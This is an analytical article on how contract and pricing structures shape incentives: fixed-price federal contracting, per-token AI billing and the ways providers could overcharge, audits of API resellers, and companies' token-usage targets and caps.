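On April 30, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), which makes fixed-price contracts the government's default. Officials who want to use another type must justify it in writing. The agency head must also approve any such contract worth more than $100 million at the Pentagon, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security or $10 million elsewhere. Emergency work, research and development, and the early development of major systems are exempt from this approval.

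The White House counted about $120 billion committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024. Consultants spend much of their time on research, analysis and writing, which AI can speed up, so the order could change incentives in work where AI would help a lot. If the $10 million software job moved from a fixed fee to a fixed price, the company's gain from AI would rise from nothing to $3 million. The government would get none of that saving until it set the next price.

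Firms that advise contractors expect problems with fixed-price contracts. Mayer Brown's *New Executive Order Makes Fixed-Price Contracts the Government's Default* (2026) warns that when an agency cannot define the work clearly, these contracts often lead to higher prices or disputes about what the price covers. Redstone GCI's *Fixed-Price Contracting Returns as the Default for Federal Contractors* predicts that companies selling services will be affected most, and advises them to prepare for a possible influx of change orders. Both firms may gain from contractors' anxiety, but Bajari and Tadelis's model points to the same risk.

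President Barack Obama called for a preference for fixed-price contracts in 2009, but such efforts have often changed government buying less than the rhetoric suggested, Crowder (2026) writes in *How Fixed-Price Contracts Are Raising the Stakes for GovCon*. Crowder, an executive at a company that sells software to contractors, expects the current attempt to have more effect because purchasing rules now require extra justification for some other types of contract, but he does not expect a wholesale shift.

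The clearest changes so far are in those rules. In guidance dated June 25, *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402*, Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues (2026) told agencies to update their rules by July 15 and apply the approval requirement to new solicitations from that date. Large existing contracts with at least 18 months left also need a justification, but agencies have until July 2027 to produce it.

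The order also gave agencies 90 days, until July 29, to review their ten largest contracts that were not fixed-price and try to renegotiate them. The June guidance did not cover this, and the White House budget office had issued no memo on it by July 6, according to Redstone GCI. It is unclear how many contracts agencies have converted. Agencies must report to the budget office twice a year on the contracts they approve that are not fixed-price, and those figures would show whether buying has changed.

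### Hours under a fixed-price label

An agency can adopt a fixed price and still pay for hours, because the order uses the purchasing rules' definition of a fixed-price contract. That definition includes level-of-effort contracts, which cover a set amount of work time. Under the rules, "payment is based on the effort expended rather than on the results achieved". An agency that wanted to keep buying hours could replace a time-and-materials contract with a level-of-effort contract.

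Suppose the software company agrees to provide 50,000 hours for $10.8 million, and AI allows it to finish the work in 35,000. It still owes the other 15,000 hours. If it works them, its profit stays at $0.8 million, and the government may get a better product but will pay the same amount. If it stops at 35,000 hours and falsely reports 50,000, it makes an extra $3 million.

Rhodes and colleagues closed part of this loophole. Their guidance treats level-of-effort contracts like hourly and cost-plus ones, so the agency head must approve any that reach the thresholds. The Pentagon can still sign one for $90 million without that approval, though the contracting officer must record why the contract pays for a level of effort. Research and development, the work for which the purchasing rules recommend these contracts, is exempt at any size.

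An older condition in the rules may matter more. Officials may use a level-of-effort contract only if they have reasonable assurance that less effort would not achieve the intended result. That assurance is harder to get when work that used to take 50,000 hours might take 35,000 with AI. The company is usually best placed to know, but it could lose 15,000 hours of paid work by telling the government.

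## The token as a unit of price

Companies that use AI through a provider usually pay by the token, as a lawyer's client might pay by the hour. In both cases the seller counts the units. But an hour has a fixed length, while tokens are longer in some models than in others. The customer sees the text that the model returns but cannot be sure how the model divided it into tokens.

### What customers pay for

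Anthropic charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for its Claude Sonnet 5 model, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Input is everything the model reads, and output is everything it generates. Most models keep no memory between requests, so in a conversation the customer's software has to resend all the earlier messages as input each time.

Providers charge much less for cached tokens, which are input they have recently processed and stored. In *Tokens*, Ward (2026) estimates that fresh input costs at least ten times as much as cached input, and output five times as much as fresh input, so one token can cost 50 times as much as another. Ward's coding work with Claude used 1.55 billion tokens across 7,426 requests, or about 208,000 per request. At Claude Opus 5 prices, only 16 percent of the cost would have come from text Claude wrote, and the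 rest from storing and rereading earlier text.

Unneeded text can cost more than its price as output, because if it stays in the conversation, the customer pays for it again each time the model processes it as input. A thousand unneeded tokens cost 1.5 cents at Sonnet 5's output price. Including them in 50 further requests, at a tenth of the normal input price, would add another 1.5 cents.

Token prices follow the provider's costs fairly closely, because a model generates its output one token at a time and each token takes another round of computation. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which a model's energy use rose in proportion to the length of its output, and reports measurements that agree. Like hourly billing, a price per token also suits jobs of uncertain length, such as fixing a bug, which might take 500 tokens or 50,000.

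### Tokens of different sizes

A tokenizer is software that splits text into tokens, and different model families use different tokenizers. Playcode, a company that sells an AI website builder, ran the same 2,888-character code file through several tokenizers for *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*.

| Model | Tokens in the file | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.x | 681 | 4.2 |
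| Grok 4.5 | 718 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 | 3.7 |
| Claude, older tokenizer | 898 | 3.2 |
| Claude, newest tokenizer | 1,178 | 2.5 |

If GPT and Claude had the same price per token, reading this file would cost 73 percent more with Claude. For English prose, the gap is about 40 percent. Per-token prices are therefore a poor guide to what a job will cost, even when every provider counts tokens honestly.

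A provider can also change its tokenizer without changing its price per token. Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept Opus 4.6's price per token when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, but said that the same text could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* describes tests in which developer Abhishek Ray measured an average increase of 32.5 percent on real coding work and 47 percent on technical documentation. According to OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, requests sent through the company's marketplace for AI models contained 32 to 45 percent more tokens, although discounts for cached text offset much of the extra cost.

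Sonnet 5 also has a new tokenizer, which produces about 30 percent more tokens than its predecessor's for the same text. Willison calls this "effectively a 30% price increase". An introductory discount more than offset it until the end of August. A text that cost $3 to read with the previous model cost about $2.60 at the discounted rate of $2 per million tokens, but costs about $3.90 at the full price.

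Anthropic disclosed both changes and said that the Opus 4.7 tokenizer improved how the model processes text, so customers may have received better work for the extra money. Anthropic's costs may have risen too, because the model must process the additional tokens. But a customer who compared only the two price lists would not have expected a larger bill.

### Three ways to inflate a bill

A dishonest provider can report more tokens than the model generated, have the model write more than the task needs, or run a cheaper model than the one it bills for. The equivalents in a law firm would be padding a timesheet, spending real hours on pointless research, and charging a partner's rate for a junior lawyer's work.

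Suppose a customer's work takes a million output tokens at $15, and generating them costs the provider $9. The table shows what the provider would gain from each kind of cheating. (The costs are invented.)

| What the provider does | Customer pays | Provider's cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges honestly | $15.00 | $9.00 | $6.00 |
| Reports 25% more tokens than it generated | $18.75 | $9.00 | $9.75 |
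| Generates 25% more tokens than the task needs | $18.75 | $11.25 | $7.50 |
| Uses a model that costs a third as much to run | $15.00 | $3.00 | $12.00 |

Overreporting token counts is more profitable than adding unneeded text because the provider doesn't have to generate the extra tokens. It is also harder to detect, since the customer receives the same answer. Unneeded text is visible in an ordinary answer, but it is much harder to call dishonest because a long explanation may waste an expert's money and still be what a beginner wanted.

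Many models give better answers if they do more computation before replying, and customers pay for that computation, though they may not see it. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that providers have a financial incentive to increase it even when it adds little to the quality of the answer. The paper proposes an auction in which payment depends on the value of the work, similar to contracts that pay for quality.

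### The incentive to misreport

In the model that Velasco and colleagues use to study misreporting, the customer is the principal and the provider is the agent. Moral hazard arises because the provider sees how the model generated the text and the customer does not. In most models of this kind the principal designs the contract, but here the agent sets the price as well. The provider's profit on an answer is

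U = r × L′ − c × L − m.

The model generates L tokens, and the provider reports L′ and charges r for each reported token. Each generated token costs the provider c, and working out a false report may cost a further m. An honest provider has L′ = L and m = 0. The cost of generation depends only on L, so each extra reported token adds r to the profit as long as m does not rise.

A provider can report more tokens than the model generated without changing the answer, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Suppose a model answers a customer's question with "Damascus", which it generates as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the word. Running the answer through a public tokenizer wouldn't prove the overcharge, because models sometimes generate the same text as different tokens.

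One remedy would be to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token. Many services have the model choose only from a shortlist, the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 95 percent. A report is plausible if every token in it was on the shortlist at that point in the text. If any token was not, the customer can show that the report is false.

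Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible report is NP-hard, so no known method can do it for every text in time that grows only polynomially with the text's length. They start from another hard problem, finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. For any network, they construct a case in which a report is plausible only if it never uses the same token twice, so each plausible report corresponds to a route that never returns to the same point. A fast method for finding the longest plausible report would therefore also solve the route problem.

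This result gives customers only limited protection. A provider can profit from a report that is longer than the truth without finding the longest one possible, just as a lawyer can add half an hour to every timesheet without knowing the largest number of hours the client would believe. The theorem also concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary answers may be easier.

To estimate a provider's possible gain, the researchers generated answers to 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models, and looked for plausible ways to report more tokens than the model had used. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, they could overstate the number of tokens, and so the bill, by up to 11.2 percent when the threshold p was 0.99, 1.8 percent when it was 0.95 and 0.28 percent when it was 0.90. A lower threshold shortens the shortlist, leaving fewer plausible ways to split the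 text. At 0.99, the provider's profit rose by more than 10.5 percent even after the cost of checking that the reports were plausible.

Customers' actual losses could be smaller or larger than these figures. They could be smaller because the method worked only when the researchers set the model to choose its words unusually randomly, as someone might for creative writing. A company that uses AI to check invoices would probably choose a more predictable setting. Losses could be larger because the researchers assumed that the provider discloses the probabilities. Providers may refuse for fear of helping competitors copy their models, and a provider that discloses nothing doesn't have to keep its reports plausible.

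### When a rival advertises a lower price

Competition would normally be expected to discipline a seller who overcharges. Velasco and colleagues argue that it can have the opposite effect if customers compare prices per token. Suppose an honest provider charges $15 per million tokens and a dishonest rival offers the same model for $12, or 80 percent of the price. If the rival reports 1.25 times as many tokens as it generates, it collects

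0.8 × 1.25 = 1

times as much for each answer. Customers pay the same to either provider, but those who look only at the advertised price choose the rival. The honest provider loses business even though its service is no more expensive.

Competition also lowers profit margins, which makes a given amount of cheating more valuable in relation to honest profit. A provider that spends $6 to generate a million tokens and sells them for $15 makes $9. Overstating the count by 11.2 percent brings in another $1.68, which raises its profit by 19 percent. If competition had left it with a profit of only $3 on the same sales, the extra $1.68 would raise its profit by 56 percent. (Both figures ignore the cost of working out the false report.)

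Customers can protect themselves by comparing the total cost of the same job at several providers. In the example, they would find that both providers charge $15. This comparison is easiest for models that anyone can download and run, because many companies sell access to the same model. It is harder when the answers vary in length or only one company offers the model.

### Paying by the character

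An incentive-compatible price is one under which the seller cannot gain by misreporting. Velasco and colleagues consider prices that are additive, meaning that the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens. They prove that an additive price is incentive-compatible if and only if it depends on the characters in the text in this way:

price of the text = sum over all characters of (number of times the character appears × its price).

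The word "Damascus" illustrates why. If one way of splitting it into tokens cost more than another, the provider would sometimes gain by reporting the more expensive split. To prevent this, every split must cost the same. Tokenizers generally include every single character as a token, so one possible split is into eight single letters, and the price of the word must equal the combined price of its letters. If the price depends only on the letters, splitting the word differently earns the provider nothing extra.

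If every character has the same price, the customer pays for the length of the text, which anyone can count. A price per request that ignores length would also remove the incentive to split tokens, but the theorem doesn't cover it because such a price isn't additive.

Providers could switch to charging per character without changing their average profit margin. They would multiply the price per token by the average number of tokens per character in a sample of their answers. At four characters per token, $15 per million tokens becomes $3.75 per million characters. Changing the tokenizer, as Opus 4.7 did, would then not affect the price of a given text, and providers would gain from developing tokenizers that need fewer tokens.

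However, the profit on each answer would be less predictable. If generating a million tokens costs $12 and the text has only three characters per token, the provider charges $11.25 and loses 75 cents. In the researchers' test with the small Llama model, a provider with an average margin of 20 percent made a profit on 92.4 percent of answers. The losses came from answers with unusually few characters per token, such as those in languages other than English.

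Tokenizers tend to split text in some languages into more tokens, so speakers of those languages pay more and would benefit from a price per character. The plain-language summary of *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* describes such a price as a partial correction of this unfairness. But the theorem allows different characters to have different prices, so a provider could charge more for, say, Thai letters. It could not do the same for German, because German shares most of its letters with English.

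Charging per character removes a provider's gain from misreporting how the model split a text into tokens, but the provider still gains from unneeded text. As Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, a provider whose model writes 5,000 characters where 4,000 would do still collects 25 percent more. Charging per character also doesn't prevent a provider from substituting a cheaper model, because that model's answer has just as many characters to charge for.

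### Reasoning that the customer cannot read

Counting characters works only if the customer can see them. Many current models generate reasoning tokens while working towards an answer. Providers often show customers only a summary of this reasoning, but charge for all of it at the output price. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that used 2,624 reasoning tokens to produce an answer of a few hundred tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the reasoning would cost about 4 cents and the answer about half a cent.

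The customer in that example has to trust the provider's count for most of the bill. If the provider reported 3,000 reasoning tokens instead of 2,624, the customer couldn't tell from the answer. The customer also can't tell whether the model needed that much reasoning or used half of it to recheck a result it had already confirmed. Charging per character wouldn't help, because only the provider could count the characters.

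Researchers have proposed several kinds of audit. One estimates how much reasoning a question should have needed and compares this with the bill. This is better at catching a provider that doubles its token counts than one that adds 5 percent, because the amount of reasoning can vary a lot between questions. In other audits, the provider supplies evidence about the hidden text that an auditor can verify without reading all of the text.

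For visible text, Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed an audit that builds up evidence one answer at a time. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and after each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ × E.

E is the number of tokens the provider reports minus the number the model would use on average for the same text, and λ is a small positive number that the auditor chooses. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the score does not tend to rise, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. If the provider adds five tokens to the reported count for every answer and λ is 0.01, the score grows by about 5 percent each time and, ignoring random variation, passes 20 after about 62 answers. In the paper's experiments, the audit detected dishonest providers within about 70 answers.

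To calculate the average, the auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Anyone can obtain these for a model that is free to download, but a regulator might have to require providers of other models to give access to them. The reliability of any audit depends on the evidence the provider supplies.

### Reasons to stay honest

A provider that misreports tokens breaks its contract and risks its reputation. This is a good reason to trust a large developer more than an unknown reseller, since the developer would lose far more if a former employee exposed the misreporting. Velasco and colleagues reply that carmakers falsified emissions data even though they had reputations to protect, and that much of the market consists of smaller providers with less to lose.

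Customers watch their bills closely. Developers measured the effect of the Opus 4.7 tokenizer soon after its release, and they would probably also notice if a provider inflated its counts by a third without announcing it. A smaller increase, or one confined to hidden reasoning, would be easier to miss. Some of these checks also depend on the provider. Willison's tool, for example, gets its counts from Anthropic's token-counting service.

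Several newer models have needed fewer tokens for the same work, which is hard to explain if providers are mainly trying to sell more tokens. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that Claude Opus 4.5 cost 67 percent more per token than Sonnet but used 76 percent fewer tokens to reach the same result, so a task that cost $1 with Sonnet cost about 40 cents with Opus. Gemini 3 used 74 percent fewer tokens than Gemini 2.5. Opus 4.7 was an exception, using 47 percent more tokens than its predecessor because of its tokenizer. These comparisons suggest that providers compete on the cost of a finished task as well as the price per token, but they don't show that all the remaining tokens were necessary.

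Falling token prices reduce the money at stake but not the incentive to overstate token counts. A provider that reports 10 percent more tokens than it used adds 10 percent to the bill at any price.

Providers have more reason not to generate unneeded text when computing power is scarce. In the earlier example, the provider earned an extra $3.75 by generating 250,000 tokens that the customer didn't need. If another customer is waiting to buy the same number at the same price, the provider could earn that $3.75 honestly, like a busy law firm that resells its freed hours. But a shortage doesn't discourage misreporting, which takes little or no computing power, and it makes substituting a cheaper model more tempting, because that frees chips for other customers.

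### Evidence from live services

Velasco and colleagues show that providers can cheat and have an incentive to, but do not test whether any do. Other researchers have tested commercial services, mostly from companies that resell access to other developers' models. The evidence from these tests is strongest for substitution.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Tests of three resellers found evidence, at some of their access points, consistent with false claims about which model was running. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognize models by their answers and applied it to ten resellers. When GPT-5 was requested, the software attributed 97 percent of the answers from OpenAI's own service to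 that model, but only 13 percent of those from one reseller and 35 percent of those from another. Differences this large are hard to explain without a different model, although a reseller could also change the answers by altering the customer's request.

Lin and colleagues also checked the resellers' bills for another model, GPT-4o. Eight of the ten matched the advertised prices and reported tokens. One was 7.6 percent too high, and another was $11.09 instead of $6.81, or 62.8 percent too high. A matching bill shows only that the reseller calculated the charge correctly from the tokens it reported. One of the eight reported about 365,000 output tokens, compared with 201,000 from OpenAI's own service for almost the same amount of input. Longer answers, a different model or false reporting could each explain the difference.

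*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to evidence of misreporting. The researchers sent identical requests to 20 resellers and to the developers' own services. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the developers did. For one question, OpenAI's service counted 36 input tokens, while three resellers counted more than 4,400, most of them cached. The researchers could check account balances at six resellers, including one of these three, which had charged for the extra tokens. At 30 cents per million cached tokens, 4,224 of them would cost about a tenth of a cent, or roughly $1,270 over a million requests.

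The reseller may really have sent those tokens to the model. Many services add their own instructions to each request, which would show up as a fixed block of cached text. The customer would then pay for text they hadn't asked for, but the count would be accurate. Some resellers reported fewer tokens than the developers, which suggests at least part of the variation comes from different ways of counting.

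Whatever the cause, customers of that reseller seem to have received poor service. Wu and colleagues asked it questions that the real Claude Opus 5 could usually answer and cheaper models often could not. In the first round of tests, its version of Opus 5 answered 42 percent correctly, while Anthropic's own answered 99 percent. Seven of the ten resellers with low advertised prices gave noticeably different answers from the official service for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

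*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that checks AI services for unneeded text. The researchers ask each question twice, once with a request to explain the answer step by step. If the request makes little difference to the length, the service may already be lengthening its answers. They flagged 7 of 15 live services but say this does not prove deliberate inflation. Their definition of inflation also includes undisclosed changes that a provider makes to improve its answers.

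Another reason for caution is that the results differed by model. The audit flagged none of the four services that offered GPT-4o mini, but seven of the ten that offered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 or smaller versions of them. Chen and colleagues had calibrated the audit on other models, so it may have detected that the newer GPT models give long explanations without being asked. Running the same audit on OpenAI's own service would help to show whether the flags came from the models or from dishonest resellers.

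There is no good evidence that a major developer has misreported its token counts, but these studies were not designed to find any. Wu and colleagues, for example, treated the developers' own counts as correct and measured the resellers against them.

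## When AI use itself is rewarded

A law firm that bills by the hour may lose money by using AI, but in early 2026 some technology companies treated heavy use of AI as a sign of good work, so some of their employees used more of it than their work needed. This became known as tokenmaxxing, or using as many tokens as possible. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying "if your $500K engineer isn't burning $250K in tokens, something is wrong".

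Tokens are easier to waste than hours. A lawyer who works unneeded hours loses that time, but an engineer who leaves an AI agent running overnight on a pointless task loses almost nothing, because the employer pays for the tokens.

### Leaderboards and budgets

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers by the number of AI tokens they used. Together they used more than 60 trillion in 30 days, according to Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Engineers told Gergely that colleagues near the top were producing throwaway work, according to *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter. The leaderboard came down in April, after press reports.

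Gergely estimates that those tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, which is probably much too high. That works out to about $15 per million tokens, the price of Claude Sonnet 5's output, but most of the tokens coding agents use are input. At Sonnet 5's input price of $3 per million, they would cost about $180 million before any discounts.

Amazon employees had AI agents do trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. The company said the figures would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were watching the figures anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech has a tokenmaxxing habit*. Amazon closed the leaderboard in May but still tracks AI use. In new guidance to staff in October, a senior Amazon engineer called token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity, according to Osmonbekov's *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*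 (2026).

Some employees inflated their AI use without hoping to win anything. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that they asked AI questions the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes they planned to throw away. The engineer was new to the company and feared being seen as using too little AI, the opposite of the worry that leads other workers to hide their use.

AI bills soon became a problem. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' token spending at $1,500 a month, according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T also introduced limits, and *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* (404 Media) reports that Microsoft did too.

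These accounts show that some people gamed the measures, but not how common the gaming was or how weaker pressure would have affected useful work.

### A target of 200 queries

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could study both questions because they could read every query employees sent to an AI assistant at a large medical-device company in China. The company gave the assistant to its roughly 5,000 employees outside production in March 2025. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files, so a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. After a month, only 14.8 percent of employees had tried it.

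The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. The company would warn employees the first time they fell short and fine repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay. In April, the first month of the mandate, 31.2 percent of employees used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1 percent did so in May. By the end of June, only 59.1 percent had ever used it.

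Many of the employees who did use the assistant seem to have been aiming for the target. Among those who used it in a given month, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95 percent submitted no more than 220. Each of the last few workdays accounted for 7 to 8 percent of the month's queries, compared with about 3 percent for a workday in the first half. People who consult a tool only when it helps them have no reason to stop at a round number or to need it most at the end of the month.

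Gong and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each query was related to the employee's work, and three people checked its judgments on a sample of 1,000. They counted a query as low quality if it was off-task or an exact copy of one the same employee had already sent that month. Under the 200-query target, 31 percent of queries were low quality.

The real share of filler could be lower than the measured share, because an employee might repeat a question to get a better answer. It could also be higher, because a slightly reworded question would not count as a copy, and an employee could ask something plausible about medical devices and ignore the reply. The researchers could see the questions but not what anyone did with the answers.

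### Halving the target

Employees complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters lowered the target to 100. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as a new rule while others treated it as a suggestion. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched to the lower target in July and eight more by December. The other 15 were still enforcing the 200-query target at the end of the year.

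The muddle allowed the researchers to use a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in branches that switched with the change over the same period in branches that had not. Suppose that average use in one branch falls from 110 queries a month to 75 when it adopts the lower target. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, perhaps because of a holiday. If use falls from 105 to 99 in a branch that keeps the old target, the estimated effect of switching is

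(75 − 110) − (99 − 105) = −29 queries.

(These figures are invented, though the result is close to the real one.) Gong and colleagues made the same comparison across about 44,000 monthly records, using the equation

Y = α + λ + β × L + ε.

Y is the number of queries an employee submits in a month, α is that employee's usual level, and λ is whatever affected the whole company that month. L is 1 if the employee's branch has switched and 0 otherwise. β is the effect of the lower target, and ε is everything else.

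The method assumes that use would have changed by the same amount in both groups of branches if none had switched. That seems reasonable here because the branches had similar employees, their earlier use of the assistant did not predict when they would switch, and the two groups followed similar trends beforehand. But local managers decided when to pass on the new target, and they might have made other changes at the same time.

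| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower target | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | +1% to +15% |

The number of queries fell by 30 percent relative to the average, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the fall. Under the old target, they had made up only 31 percent of all queries, so the queries that employees sent only because the target was 200 rather than 100 were far worse than the average query. A manager who read a random sample of queries under the old target would have found that more than two thirds looked useful, and might have concluded that the target was working.

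The estimate for work-related queries is less certain. When the researchers allowed each branch to have its own trend, these queries fell by 8.7 a month, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for a smaller share of the total decline, about 73 percent. The average also combines opposite changes. Employees who had been submitting close to 200 queries sent about 20 fewer work-related ones each month after the switch, while everyone else sent about 14 more. The higher target had therefore produced some work-related use among the people who complied with it, although it isn't clear that they needed the answers.

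The 7 percent rise in sales, estimated from more than 500 salespeople in eight branches, is the most striking result and the hardest to explain. Gong and colleagues suggest that the salespeople had more time to sell, used the assistant better or spent less of the end of the month catching up on queries, but they cannot separate these explanations with their data. None looks large enough to explain the rise. If a low-quality query takes two minutes, sending 28 fewer saves less than an hour a month. The measured relationship between sales and each kind of query would also account for a rise of only about 0.7 percent. The true effect may be near the bottom of the range, or the branches that switched may have benefited from something else. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that using the assistant less did not hurt the salespeople.

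### The case for making people start

The strongest defense of usage targets is that people often won't try a new tool without a push. "Humans are rigid in how they do things," the technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg, although he also thought that Amazon's leaderboard did not sound healthy. Employees who distrust AI won't find out whether they are right if they never use it, and about 30 percent of developers have little or no trust in what AI produces, according to *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), an article for the software research group DORA.

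The medical-device company's experience supports this argument. The share of employees who had used the assistant rose from 14.8 percent to 46 percent in a single month. The mandate began everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, and some employees would have tried the assistant anyway. But word of mouth alone is unlikely to explain such a fast rise.

However, this is a much stronger argument for getting people to send their first few queries than for making them send 200. Baker's point about imperfect measures applies here, because an employee's tenth query may well teach them something, but the 200th, typed on the last afternoon of the month, probably doesn't. Lowering the target did not seem to discourage beginners either, since first-time use rose briefly around the time branches switched. But Gong and colleagues compared only two targets, so their results cannot show whether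 20 queries would have been enough, or whether the company could have dropped the requirement after the first two months.

An employer can also count people instead of queries. Jake Paul, an analyst quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources managers, distinguishes between whether employees use AI and how many tokens they use. According to the Miami Herald, Amazon had a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week. One request a week is enough for a developer to count toward such a target, so nobody gains by sending thousands. But the company learns very little about whether the AI helped.

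The study covers one firm and one tool, and the results may not carry over to software companies. A chat assistant responds only when someone types, which limits how much an employee can waste. A coding agent can run for hours unattended, so the same pressure to use AI could cost far more. But if coding agents are more useful than a 2025 chatbot, a push to try them may also be more valuable.

### Using tokens to find the best workers

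Conaway also defends token counts as a way for a company to find its most skilled AI users, who can then teach their colleagues. Shopify has used them this way. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he asks the heaviest users what they are working on, which would be awkward for anyone who had been using tokens for show. The company has since renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition.

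On its own, the token count is a poor guide to output, even when nobody is gaming it. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers for five weeks at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools and sets no target for token use. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to the code). Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, engineers at the 90th percentile of token use used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th.

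At that rate, ten times the tokens would be associated with about 35 percent more commits. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of their own salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive. That may be true of one exceptional person, but it would be a bad basis for a policy. Commits are also an imperfect measure, because engineers at JetBrains may have used AI for design, research and code review, which commits leave out.

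### Whether caps go too far

A cap on tokens could create the opposite problem. If employees are wasting tokens, a cap may save money without hurting their work. But a cap is also based only on input, so it can discourage an engineer from using AI on a difficult job where it would be worth the expense. The engineer may then spend two days on the job, which the employer also has to pay for.

The JetBrains figures allow a rough estimate of a sensible limit on token spending. Suppose an engineer who uses $1,500 of tokens a month produces work worth $20,000, and that doubling the tokens causes the value of the work to rise by 10 percent. Going from $1,500 to $3,000 would then add $2,000 of work for another $1,500, but going from $3,000 to $6,000 would add only $2,200 of work for another $3,000. The best limit would be about $3,000, where an extra dollar of tokens adds only a dollar of work. However,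 the 10 percent estimate is uncertain. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 25 percent, which would put the best limit anywhere from under $600 to about $13,000. Agarwal and colleagues also stress that engineers chose how much to use, so an imposed limit might have a different effect.

A per-person limit falls mainly on the heaviest users, who are not obviously the most wasteful. At JetBrains, the top third of users accounted for 79 percent of all tokens. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the share of each group's tokens that did not vary with its commits. It was at most about 36 percent for the heaviest users and just over 50 percent for everyone else. But the heaviest users used so many tokens overall that they accounted for nearly three quarters of those that did not vary with commits. A cap would reduce both this use and the use that goes with commits, and a manager can't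 tell the two apart from the token count. The tokens that did not vary with commits were not all wasted, since engineers used some of them for planning and learning.

In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found signs that economizing does the most harm on hard tasks. In their simulation, one language model played an employee supervising another model that was repairing software. The researchers told some of the simulated employees to keep asking for more work and others to get a correct result cheaply.

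| | Told to keep going | Told to be thrifty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 21,100 | 9,400 |
| Tasks solved, overall | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Medium tasks solved | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Hard tasks solved | 39.8% | 25.0% |

The thrifty employees gave up too early on the hard tasks, which may be the ones where help is worth most. A company that looked only at the overall success rate would miss this and think it had halved its token use without losing anything. These employees were simulated and followed instructions, whereas real ones can ask for a larger budget or finish the job by hand. Neither this study nor the one at JetBrains tested an actual cap.

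Some companies let employees override limits on their AI spending. Shopify's system can cut off an employee's access when their spending jumps within a day, and the employee can restore it if the spending was deliberate. Thawar said this had caught runaway AI agents and exposed faults in the company's own systems. Salesforce let engineers exceed a monthly maximum by pressing a button, but it also set a minimum. Gergely, who spoke to an engineer there, reports that developers used tokens on projects they would never release.

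Employers can also make each request cheaper. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, a consultant said that many people use Anthropic's expensive Opus models even to write emails, which a cheaper model could do as well. Agarwal and colleagues recommend trying cheaper models, and sending the AI less text to reread, before capping anyone's use. They also advise companies to check the bill and not just the token count. In one test they cite, removing 38 percent of the text that an AI agent received from its tools raised the cost by 7 percent, because the agent took extra steps to find what was missing.

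## Paying for outcomes and what it distorts

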